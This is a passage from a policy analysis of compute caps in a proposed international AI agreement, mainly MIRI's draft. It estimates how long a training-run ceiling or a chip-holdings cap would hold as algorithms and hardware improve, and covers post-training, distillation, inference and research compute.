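| 36B-A4B | 0.7 × 10^24 | 58.6% | 80.8% | 25.2% |
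| 7B | 1.0 × 10^24 | 44.6% | 75.6% | 19.5% |
| 375B-A23B | 2.5 × 10^24 | 70.2% | 87.3% | 32.0% |
| 32B | 4.7 × 10^24 | 62.6% | 82.8% | 25.2% |

The 7B model also solves 72% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 90% of the problems in a 2026 mathematics competition for school students. A training run at the ceiling can therefore produce a useful programming assistant that fits on a personal computer.

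The two middle-sized models, 36B-A4B and 32B, were trained on the same data. 36B-A4B uses about a seventh as many parameters per token as 32B, so training it took about a seventh of the compute, yet it scores within a few points of 32B on every test given to both. A cap on total FLOP therefore favours designs that activate only part of a large model for each token.

Training the largest model, 375B-A23B, would take 2.5 times the compute the ceiling allows. If training methods became ten times more efficient each year, developers could train an equally capable model within the ceiling about five months later.

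Harder tests show a wider gap between small models and the best ones. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, scores similarly to 36B-A4B on the tests in the table. But Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Muse Glimmer only 6 on the newest version of that index, compared with 33 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, 36B-A4B scores 2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scores 23%. None of these tests measures the ability to cause a catastrophe, so they can't show how much of the safety margin is left.

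### How long the ceiling holds

Suppose that the feared capability would need 10^27 FLOP with the methods of the year in which the agreement starts. The ceiling is a thousand times lower. With the formula for the lifetime of a run cap,

t = ln(10^27 / 10^24) / ln(g) = 6.91 / ln(g)

If the capability would need only 10^26 FLOP, the ratio is 100 and the numerator is 4.61.

| Efficiency growth rate | Lifetime if the capability needs 10^27 FLOP | Lifetime if it needs 10^26 FLOP |
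|---|---|---|
| g = 3 | 6.3 years | 4.2 years |
| g = 10 | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| g = 60 | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

These lifetimes start on the date the 10^27 or 10^26 FLOP estimate applies to. If negotiators make the estimate while drafting and the agreement takes effect two years later, they must subtract two years from each lifetime. At g = 10, the ceiling would then last one year in the 10^27 case and would fail on the day it took effect in the 10^26 case.

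MIRI wants the halt to last as long as it takes to solve the alignment problem (making AI systems reliably act as their developers intend), potentially decades. No entry in the table is close to that long. The draft therefore allows officials to change the ceiling and bans much of the research that raises g. If the ban held g to 1.5, the ceiling would last 17 years in the 10^27 case.

The figures of 10^27 and 10^26 are only illustrations. The calculation also assumes that an average rate from runs of many sizes would still hold if every new run were small, which is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look.

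### Whether progress continues at a fixed scale

Much of the past gain in efficiency may have depended on growth in compute, as Byrnes also argues. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older architecture, to the transformer, and the other was the Chinchilla correction. Compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year over the long run, so developers gained more from both every year.

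This source of progress would run out under a cap on training runs. The ceiling fails in the 10^27 case only if the compute needed falls to 10^24 FLOP. A method that saves nine-tenths of the compute at 10^27 FLOP but nothing at 10^24 achieves only part of that reduction. If most innovations were like this, progress would slow as the requirement approached the ceiling, and the lifetimes in the table would be too short.

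*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case. Let K be capability, A the quality of algorithms and C training compute. The usual model is

K = A × C

so better algorithms help equally at every scale. In the extreme case, they help only while there is enough compute to exploit them:

K = C × min(A, C)

Once A exceeds C, further improvements in A add nothing, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can never exceed K = C². If the dangerous capability lay above that level, a fixed cap on training runs would prevent it indefinitely.

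However, the same paper also argues that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were making their runs larger. If a limit kept every run small, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well at that size, as academic researchers with few chips already do to some extent.

Ho and colleagues also found some direct evidence of progress at a fixed level of compute by comparing models trained with nearly the same amount, within a factor of about 1.4 either way. Ability rose by a median of about 0.4 units a year on their scale, with estimates from 0.1 to 1.6. At the median rate, developers would get from GPT-4's ability to GPT-5's in about 2.6 years, compared with three and a half years under the fitted trend.

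This makes complete stagnation unlikely, but it does not establish that g would stay at 10 if all training runs were small. The comparisons come from years when smaller developers could copy the methods and use the outputs of others who were training much larger models. The sevenfold saving in K2-Horizon shows that large gains are possible below 10^24 FLOP, but it has the same limitation, because engineers had developed much of the underlying design for larger systems. It also comes from a single pair of models.

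### Further training of older models

The lifetimes in the table apply only to models trained from scratch after the agreement starts. Developers trained older models with far more compute than the ceiling allows. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement estimates that, as of 2025, about 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling.

The lower limit on post-training exists for this reason. Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications even to models they cannot recall. But small amounts of further training can matter a great deal. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 set a new state of the art with less total training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had expanded post-training.

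*K2-Horizon* reports that post-training raised its largest model's score on Terminal-Bench from 38% to 70%. The final stage, training on demonstrations, used 330 billion tokens, or about 5 × 10^22 FLOP by the rule of thumb. That is half of what the draft would allow for an older model. It excludes the earlier reinforcement learning and the extra compute for long inputs, so post-training as a whole may have exceeded 10^23 FLOP.

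Suppose a developer owns a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train before the agreement, and that later enhancements are worth 5 to 20 times the compute, the range Heim and Koessler cite. The improved model would be equivalent to one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the feared capability needs 10^27 FLOP, the remaining margin is a factor of 5 to 20, compared with 1,000 for a new run at the ceiling.

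For the first few years, the most capable systems would probably be models trained before the agreement and improved afterward. It would take about a year of algorithmic progress at g = 10, or two at g = 3, before a run at the ceiling could match an unimproved model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Lowering the ceiling would not affect the older models, so the agreement's start date may matter more than the exact limit. A later start would also leave more capable models in public hands, since the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

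The draft also limits each post-training run to 10^23 FLOP, but its definitions leave unclear whether several runs on the same model count together. A developer might therefore be able to exceed that amount over several runs. Inspectors could still refuse to approve later runs, since anything above 10^22 FLOP needs their consent.

### Training on the outputs of older models

Developers could also keep training new small models on the outputs of large older ones. Epoch AI lists this among the main ways companies with little compute keep up with richer competitors. The K2-Horizon team generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training. For the final stage, it mainly used other developers' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, to write tasks and demonstrate solutions. The compute figures above exclude all of this.

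The draft agreement defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so its ceiling would not count the compute used to generate training data with a finished model. A developer could use far more than 10^24 FLOP to prepare data for a run that stays within the ceiling. The approved list of methods might close this gap, because the draft includes data generation among the techniques that officials may regulate, and inspectors would see the training data.

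If officials allowed it, progress at the ceiling would probably be fast at first, while new small models caught up with the old large ones. It would then slow because there would be no stronger models to learn from.

### More computation when the model is used

The draft does not limit inference. Barnett explains that MIRI's plan would permit inference on existing systems, which MIRI considers safe. The approved list of methods would not cover prompting either, since prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged.

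Inkling 2 Mini passes each token through its middle layers three times, which is one way to get more from a small model. Thinking Machines tested a research version with an adjustable number of passes. It estimated that going from one pass to three raised the length of task the model could do without writing out its reasoning from 16 to 37 seconds, measured by how long the task takes people. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, performance kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as the model had used in training. The extra passes did not help it recall more facts.

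According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), the model matches one with five times as many active parameters, and it writes about 152,000 tokens for each task in the index. Such gains require chips and time on every use. Barnett notes that a dangerous amount of inference might therefore be practical only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. If so, inspectors would have to examine what people use the chips for, as well as whether they are training a model.

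### The benefits a low ceiling gives up

A ceiling this low would prevent harmless and useful models as well as dangerous ones. The EU's reporting threshold is ten times higher, and the threshold in SB 53, California's law on frontier models, is a hundred times higher. A commenter on MIRI's essay warned that governments might dismiss a ban on models that current law does not treat as advanced. A co-author replied that they had based the number more on safety than on political feasibility.

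MIRI also accepts the economic objection, writing in its essay that too low a threshold would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". It wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk. But it considers a ceiling that is too high the worse error, because it could allow a system that nobody can contain, while the benefits lost to a low ceiling could still be gained later. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the cost.

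They also note that people could keep using existing models and that the technical body could exempt medical and other specialised projects. The main loss would be future general-purpose models. MIRI suggests this loss might be temporary, because scaling laws would become more reliable if a halt stopped progress in methods and data, and officials could then perhaps predict how far they could safely raise the ceiling.

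The errors are not equally bad, which is a good argument for caution but is not enough to choose 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. That choice depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is at each level, and MIRI says nobody knows. How much people lose under the ceiling also depends on g. If methods keep improving, developers can build better models within the cap every year, so people lose less, but the protection runs out sooner. If the research ban works, the ceiling lasts longer and people forgo more benefits.

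## A fixed limit on chip holdings compared with a limit on runs

MIRI's ceiling applies to each training run separately. It does not restrict how many runs or experiments a developer carries out, or how heavily people use the finished models. A cap on chip holdings restricts all of this work together, because all of it needs chips. How long the cap lasts depends partly on how its drafters measure a chip.

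A fixed limit might allow a company or state to own at most 100,000 H100-equivalents. This is close to the scale of frontier training. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says a cutting-edge model requires more than 100,000 chips. The allowance is about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, an Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

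### The largest run that a fixed stock allows

The party's largest run follows from the formula for training compute, with the combined speed S written as the number of chips, n, times the speed of each, s:

C = n × s × u × T

At 989 trillion FLOP/s each, 100,000 H100s have a combined speed of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If the party achieves 40% of that speed, it performs about 4 × 10^19 FLOP every second. This adds up to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year.

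A run cap limits C directly. Under a holdings cap, which limits only the hardware, the owner can still increase C by running its chips for longer, and can try to raise their utilisation. Stretching a run from 90 days to a year gives about four times as much compute, equivalent to about 15 months of progress in methods at g = 3, or 7 months at g = 10. The owner can get this gain only once, because it can't keep making its runs four times longer.

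The real benefit is smaller, because a long run has to start earlier. A year-long run that ends in December uses the methods of the previous December, while a 90-day run uses those of September. If the developer keeps the same methods throughout, the effective compute of a run ending on a given date is proportional to

T × g^(−T)

with T in years. This is highest when T = 1/ln(g), which is 11 months at g = 3, 5 months at g = 10 and 3 months at g = 60. At g = 3, the best length gives only 1.8 times the effective compute of a 90-day run, worth about 6 months of progress. At g = 10, a year-long run is actually worse than a 90-day one. Developers can change some of their methods partway through, so the best length is probably somewhat longer than the formula implies. Fast progress therefore discourages very long runs, but they would become more attractive if a limit slowed progress down.

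Better utilisation adds less. Raising it from 40% to 55%, the top of the range reported for recent large runs, gives 1.4 times the compute, equivalent to three to four months of algorithmic progress at g = 3.

A cap of this size is also permissive. The party could complete a run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. If a dangerous capability needed 10^27 FLOP, the party could reach it in about 293 days without any improvement in methods. To keep a 90-day run within 10^24 FLOP, drafters would have to cap holdings at about 325 H100-equivalents. No state with an AI industry could run its existing services on so few chips, so a national holdings cap cannot replace a low run cap.

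### How the unit changes the rate of decay

The cap could limit the chips' total speed or their number. An allowance of 100,000 H100-equivalents limits total speed, so it permits fewer than 100,000 chips if they are faster than the H100.

If the cap is on total speed, S stays the same, and only better methods make the largest run more capable. After t years its effective compute is

E = S × u × T × g^t

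The protection therefore decays by a factor of g each year, just as it does under a run cap. If the cap is on the number of chips, the owner can also replace old chips with faster ones. Let h be the factor by which the speed of a new chip rises each year, and s₀ the speed of a chip in the base year. Then

E = n × s₀ × u × T × (g × h)^t

and the protection decays by a factor of g × h.

The value of h is less well documented than that of g. Nvidia's H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100, which came out about two years earlier. That is growth of about 1.8 times a year, but it is based on only two products. Performance per dollar grows more slowly, at about 1.3 times a year. Speed per chip should rise faster than this if newer chips cost more, as the available prices suggest. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,000 each. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay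 proposing hard limits on AI, Aguirre (2025) prices 100 of the newer B200 chips at about $5 million, or $50,000 each.

The calculations below use h = 1.5, from a range of 1.3 to 1.8. A cap on the number of chips then weakens by a factor of 4.5 a year at g = 3, 15 at g = 10 and 90 at g = 60. The owner gets the full benefit only if it keeps replacing its chips.

Counting chips also gives manufacturers a reason to make each one bigger. They can join several pieces of silicon in a single package and sell it as one chip, as Nvidia did with the B200.

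Counting total speed avoids both problems, but the number of chips it permits falls every year, and smaller stocks are easier to hide. At h = 1.5, a party that needs 100,000 chips to fill its allowance today would need only about 13,000 five years later. MIRI's threshold for monitoring clusters, 16 H100-equivalents, would likewise equal about two new chips after five years. Aguirre acknowledges that faster hardware would bring ever smaller clusters, and eventually individual chips, under his limits.

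#### Number formats

A speed in FLOP/s means little unless the treaty also states the number format. For example, Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 B200s. Most of that tenfold difference comes from the shorter numbers that the B200 can use, and in the same format the B200 is much less than ten times faster. An allowance of 100,000 H100-equivalents might therefore permit 10,000 B200s or several times as many, depending on how drafters did the conversion.

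MIRI's draft weights a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes, which stops a manufacturer from evading the cap with a chip that is slow in the number format the treaty counts but very fast in another.

A cap on chip holdings doesn't stop an owner from training with shorter numbers on the chips it already has. On H100s, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can double the size of the largest run. MIRI's run cap closes this gap, but a holdings cap counts only what the hardware could do, so drafters would have to assume the shortest useful format from the start. Otherwise, they could lose up to one halving time, or 7.6 months at g = 3, when owners switch to 8-bit training.

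#### Memory and electric power

The limit could also be set in units of memory. Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could count it at the source. But a limit on total memory would hardly restrict training on this scale. With 80 gigabytes each, 100,000 H100s hold 8 million gigabytes. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, so this is enough for a model with 500 trillion parameters, far more than any known model has.

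A memory cap would have more effect on inference. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory as it generates text, and this is often slower than the arithmetic. Some chips with modest arithmetic speed therefore run models very well, and a cap in FLOP/s undercounts them. Shorter number formats would weaken a memory cap too, because each parameter would take up less memory.

A cap on electric power would be easier to check from outside, since power lines and cooling equipment are visible and utilities keep records. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so the party would need about 100 megawatts. This cap decays as chips become more energy-efficient. The H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100 but is rated at 700 watts, compared with 400 for the A100, so it performs about 1.8 times as many operations for the same energy. Over two years,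 that is a gain of about 1.35 times a year. At g = 3, a power cap would decay by a factor of about 4 a year, faster than a cap on total speed but more slowly than one on the number of chips.

Governments can also restrict the quality of each chip, as US export controls on China have done. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, argue that the United States should instead aim to keep its total compute ahead of China's. Restricting quality alone doesn't limit total compute, because buyers can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. About 317,000 A100s have the same combined speed as 100,000 H100s, although they use more power and are harder to connect.

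### What only a holdings cap limits

Under a holdings cap, every use of the chips draws on the same budget:

training + experiments + inference ≤ S × u × T

The party with 100,000 H100-equivalents has a budget of about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If it uses half to serve users, a quarter for experiments and a quarter to train new models, it could train one model a year with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or three with about 10^26 each. To use the whole budget on one model, it would have to shut down its services and stop all other research for a year.

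A run cap has no such effect. If the cap were 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, an owner of a million H100-equivalents could do about 40 maximum-size runs a year, try a different design in each and keep the best result. The party with 100,000 could do only four, even if it used its chips for nothing else.

Different uses compete less for chips as models need less compute to run. If that saving is threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, serving the same users at the same quality would take a sixth of the party's chips after a year instead of half. The party could use the freed third for research. This gain is also limited, because training can expand at most from a quarter of the chips to all of them. Demand might also grow and absorb the savings.

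A cap on chip holdings limits how many copies of a finished system can run at once, and this limit also loosens as each copy takes less compute to run. If the compute needed to run a system of a given quality fell threefold each year, chips with the same total speed could run about 240 times as many copies after five years.

#### Chips that remain if an agreement fails

A limit on runs lets the parties to an agreement keep accumulating chips, which they could use for larger runs if the agreement collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to "Plan A", a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to develop superintelligence safely. Plan A would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but let the total stock of compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

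The danger in that plan is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that each advance speeds up the next. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make such an explosion about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than in 2030, and if it failed in 2040, about 600 times faster. Nobody has been able to test the estimate behind these multiples. But any run cap has the same basic problem. A state with a million H100-equivalents that left MIRI's agreement could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, which is 3,000 times the ceiling. A state with 100,000 could perform 300 times the ceiling.

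Forethought also sees a case for letting the stock grow. Developers with plenty of compute can build large models that reason in readable text. If they could advance only through better methods, they might turn to smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read. A secret project could also steal better methods more easily than chips. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards banning new compute and chip factories first, because allowing more chips later would be much easier than persuading anyone to destroy valuable data centres that companies had already built. This is a good reason to agree on a holdings cap early, even if its exact level is uncertain.

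### When a holdings cap outlasts a run cap

If g is the same under each cap, a holdings cap in FLOP/s and a run cap weaken equally fast, while a holdings cap in chips weakens faster. But g might differ, because researchers need chips to test new methods and scarcity could slow their work. How much it would slow them is uncertain.

Write g_r for the efficiency growth rate under a run cap and g_h for the rate under a holdings cap. A holdings cap in FLOP/s decays more slowly if g_h is less than g_r. A cap in chips has to make up for faster hardware as well, so the condition is

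g_h × h < g_r, or g_r / g_h > h

A fixed limit on chip holdings must cut g by more than a factor of h. If h is 1.5, that means cutting g from 3 to below 2, from 10 to below 6.7, or from 60 to below 40.

Each of those reductions cuts g by about a third, but they require different amounts of disruption to research. Going from g = 3 to g = 2 lengthens the halving time from 7.6 to 12 months. Going from 10 to 6.7 lengthens it only from 3.6 to 4.4 months, and going from 60 to 40 adds about a week. If methods are improving very quickly, a slightly longer halving time is enough to offset faster chips.

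The table compares limits that initially allow the same 90-day run. It shows the effective compute of the largest run each limit allows, in units of 10^26 FLOP, with year-0 methods as the baseline and h = 1.5.

| Year | Run cap, g = 3 | Holdings cap in FLOP/s, g slowed to 2 | Holdings cap in chips, g = 3 | Holdings cap in chips, g slowed to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 14 | 9.2 |
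| 2 | 28 | 12 | 62 | 28 |
| 3 | 83 | 25 | 280 | 83 |
| 4 | 250 | 49 | 1,300 | 250 |
| 5 | 750 | 98 | 5,700 | 750 |

A holdings cap in FLOP/s that left g at 3 would give the same values as the run cap. The last column also matches the run cap, because slowing g to 2 exactly offsets h = 1.5 (2 × 1.5 = 3).

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^28 FLOP (100 in the table's units) with the methods of year 0. The run cap blocks it for 3.2 years. A cap of 100,000 chips blocks it for 2.3 years if the cap doesn't slow research. A cap on total speed that lowers g to 2 blocks it for five years.

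After five years, the largest run under a cap in chips is 7.6 times as large as under a cap in FLOP/s, whatever the value of g. This difference equals 1.8 years of progress at g = 3, less than 11 months at g = 10, and about 6 months at g = 60. The choice of unit therefore matters most when methods improve slowly.

The table leaves out the one-off gains available under a holdings cap. Running for a year instead of 90 days, raising utilisation to 55% and switching to 8-bit numbers could together increase the largest run by a factor of up to 11. If an owner used all three from the start, a cap in FLOP/s that slowed g from 3 to 2 would take about six years to become stricter than the run cap. The delay would probably be shorter, because very long runs rely on outdated methods and 8-bit numbers may lower utilisation. Drafters could avoid the delay by setting the original cap low enough to account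 for all three gains.

### Limits on speed and stock in existing proposals

Several proposals include FLOP/s limits that resemble holdings caps but cover less than everything a company or state owns. Aguirre would limit each AI system to using compute at a rate of 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the full rated speed of 100,000 H100s. He calculates the rate by dividing the compute used for each new output by the time since the previous one. Because the limit applies to each system, a company with a million H100s could run ten systems at the limit. One aim is to stop any single system from operating too quickly for people to control.

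Aguirre combines this with a limit of 10^27 FLOP on all the compute that goes into any output. The total includes training, inference and data preparation. For a small model that learned from a larger one, it also includes the larger model's training, so developers could not avoid the limit by distillation as they might under MIRI's draft. A system running at the maximum speed would use up the 10^27 FLOP in 116 days.

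His plan would also require any cluster of chips with high-speed connections and a total speed of 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, to get regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing. Chips could carry a built-in list of the chips they may connect to, which would limit the size of each cluster. A cluster limit would restrict the largest run but not the owner's total stock of chips, and developers might get around it by training one model across several clusters.

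*A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes lower limits. In their comparison of eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten list a prohibition above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) and a licence requirement above 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s). They do not specify whether the prohibition applies to a system, a data centre, a company or a state. A limit of 10^19 FLOP/s on each data centre would let a country build as many such centres as it liked, whereas a national limit of that size would be a tenth of what the hypothetical party may own.

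ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded, sets out the licence requirement more clearly in its policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. The licence would not limit how much hardware they may own.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* describes a true holdings cap, though only to study its effects on research. The cap limits the total AI hardware that an actor, such as a developer or researcher, may own and use. A cap of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, for instance, would allow 5 H100s or 16 A100s. The phrase "own and use" matters because a cap on ownership alone would let a company rent as many chips as it wanted.

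The same paper considers a budget for operations, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, which is about what one H100 performs at 40% utilisation. Like a holdings cap, this covers experiments as well as the final training run. Buying faster chips or keeping them busier doesn't let the owner run more operations, so the budget decays only at g. But someone has to measure what the chips do, not just count them, either by allocating time on central computers or with a meter built into each chip.

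#### Limits on production

Article VI of MIRI's draft makes limits on chip production optional. The draft's main approach is to track new chips from the factory into monitored facilities, however many are made. Koopmanschap and Barten found production caps in only two of the eight proposals they compared.

A production cap limits how many chips enter the stock each year. If factories may make P chips a year and each lasts L years, the stock eventually settles at P × L. For example, making 20,000 chips a year that each last five years would maintain a stock of 100,000. Until the older chips wore out, the size of the stock would depend more on how many chips existed before the agreement than on the cap.

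Stopping all chip production would remove h, because no owner could obtain faster chips. A holdings cap in chips would then decay at rate g, like a cap in FLOP/s. The total available computing speed would also fall as chips failed.

#### Limits on what a state may own

None of the policies Koopmanschap and Barten catalogue is explicitly a quota on the total number of chips a state may own. The closest precedent is a US export rule from January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the rule sorted countries into three groups. The first could buy advanced chips almost freely, while the second faced strict caps. According to CNAS (2025), another policy institute, the rule capped compute exports to most countries, but the US government has since rescinded it. The rule was intended to preserve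 the American lead, so it limited what other countries could buy and placed no limit on the United States itself.

Plan A comes closer to dividing compute between countries. Forethought reports that the United States would have 35% of the world's active compute in 2040, China 20% and all other countries 45%. These are shares of a growing total, so they would not prevent any country from increasing its holdings.

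A fixed national quota would also force states to give up chips they already have. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China without tracing them to particular companies. Under a quota of 100,000 chips, China would have to give up more than 90% of those alone, and the United States would have to give up many more chips than China. A cap on runs lets both countries keep their chips and use them for other work.

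Governments would also need a more accurate count of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough effort to trace their owners. That is ten times what the hypothetical party is allowed to own, so a state could exceed its quota many times over without appearing to.

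## Whether compute limits slow the research that weakens them

A cap on chip holdings has an advantage over a run cap if a shortage of chips slows the search for better training methods. If researchers work m times as fast, g becomes g^m, and the time to failure, ln(D/C) / ln(g), is divided by m. When g is 3, halving research speed lowers it to 1.7 and doubles the lifetime of a limit, while doubling research speed raises it to 9 and halves the lifetime. If chips get 1.5 times faster each year, a cap on the number of chips outlasts a run cap when it slows research by more than about 37% at g = 3, or 18% at g = 10.

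### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett's 2025 study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, was the first to measure how much compute researchers use to develop new methods. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those the companies carried over from their earlier models. For each one, he added up the compute for every model trained in the original paper and worked out the combined speed of the chips.

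Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Its inventors used eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together are less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat all their experiments in about 28 hours. The innovation that took the most compute, at 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, was a version of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once.

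Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no FLOP. Most of these spread the same calculation over many chips. Since the result doesn't change, researchers can test such a method with a few training steps, but they may need a lot of hardware. One of them, PTD-P, took hardware equivalent to 485 H100s.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of 8 H100s. The table applies his data to these caps and to the limits discussed earlier. Only 23 of the innovations have a hardware figure.

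| Limit on a research team | Innovations that fit |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10^21 FLOP in total (roughly GPT-2's training compute) | 21 of 36 |
| 10^22 FLOP in total (MIRI would require approval for a single run above this) | 24 of 36 |
| 10^24 FLOP in total (MIRI's ceiling for a single run) | 36 of 36 |
| 8 H100s | 13 of 23 |
| 16 H100s (the largest cluster MIRI would leave unmonitored) | 15 of 23 |
| 100,000 H100s | 23 of 23 |

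MIRI's limits are looser than the table suggests, because they apply to each run, while Barnett's figures are totals over all the experiments in a paper. All 36 innovations together took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which a party with 100,000 H100s could perform in less than 11 hours. If failed experiments had used a hundred times as much, the party would need about six weeks. Capping each party's holdings at 100,000 H100s would have done very little to slow this research.

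Barnett's count treats every innovation as equally important, so it can overstate or understate how much a compute limit would slow research. Thirteen of the 36 are more efficient ways to do mathematically equivalent calculations. They mostly save time or memory, so they help owners get more out of their chips but do little to raise g. Of the other 23, which could lower the FLOP needed, only 9 fit within 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so a limit that low would have blocked most of them. But the transformer, probably the most valuable innovation on the list, was among those that took the least compute to develop.

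#### The trend to 2028

Among innovations that needed significant compute, the FLOP used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Chip performance per dollar grew much more slowly, by a factor of 1.3 a year, so researchers must also have been spending more.

If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will require about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, with the FLOP figure excluding innovations that need negligible FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress by then. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train the leading models of 2025. Under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the median innovation of 2028 would need 1% of the permitted hardware. If that requirement kept growing 2.14 times a year, it would reach the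 cap after another six years.

The study probably understates the compute behind each innovation. It leaves out failed experiments and often the later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models. It also excludes post-training and unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

On the other hand, the researchers had little reason to economise. With fewer chips, they could have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones sooner or waited longer for results. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year, and 20 of the 27 innovations with measurable FLOP each used less than that in total. Barnett also expects that strict caps would lead researchers to look for methods that need less compute to develop and work better in small models. If so, the research that continued under a cap would be the kind that weakens it most.

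DeepSeek's experience under US export controls is a partial test of whether compute limits slow algorithmic progress. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) notes that the company trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of better methods, and DeepSeek could draw on research published by companies with far more hardware. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's main problem was the chip bans, not money. The chip shortage seems to have constrained DeepSeek without stopping it from improving its methods.

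### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Barnett measured how much compute it takes to discover a method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives evidence that the amount of compute a method saves once discovered depends heavily on the size of the training run. The paper measures this saving as the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute an old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level.

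The MIT team began with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. The team swapped single components of a small modern transformer for older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM architecture, gives a predicted reduction by a factor of 21.7, but the team measured a factor of only 7.9.

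They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes to see whether the gap between them changed with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. But a transformer with 2017-style components improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, so the later refinements appear to save about the same share of compute at any scale.

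By extrapolation, the researchers estimate a total gain of about 3,360 by 2023, for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. It has three parts:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7 from the Chinchilla correction
- 2.6 from innovations that help equally at every scale

The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two scale-dependent innovations, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

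#### If compute stops growing

A scale-dependent innovation can look like continuous progress even when nobody discovers anything new. Suppose its gain over the old method is

f(C) = k × C^δ

where C is training compute, and k and δ are constants. If compute grows by a factor of c each year, the gain grows by c^δ. The paper reports that the gain of one transformer design over the LSTM rises by 63% a year when compute follows its historical growth of 4.1 times a year, which implies a δ of about 0.35. If compute stops growing, c is 1 and the gain stays where it is. Compared with an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM, the same series of models shows no progress at all, at any date.

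A run cap would shut off this source of growth. The innovations that help at every scale together give a factor of 2.6, or only 17% a year if they arrived between 2017 and 2023. Including the team's highest estimates for better data (a factor of 3) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.68) raises g to about 1.5. At that rate, MIRI's ceiling would last 17 years in the 10^27 example.

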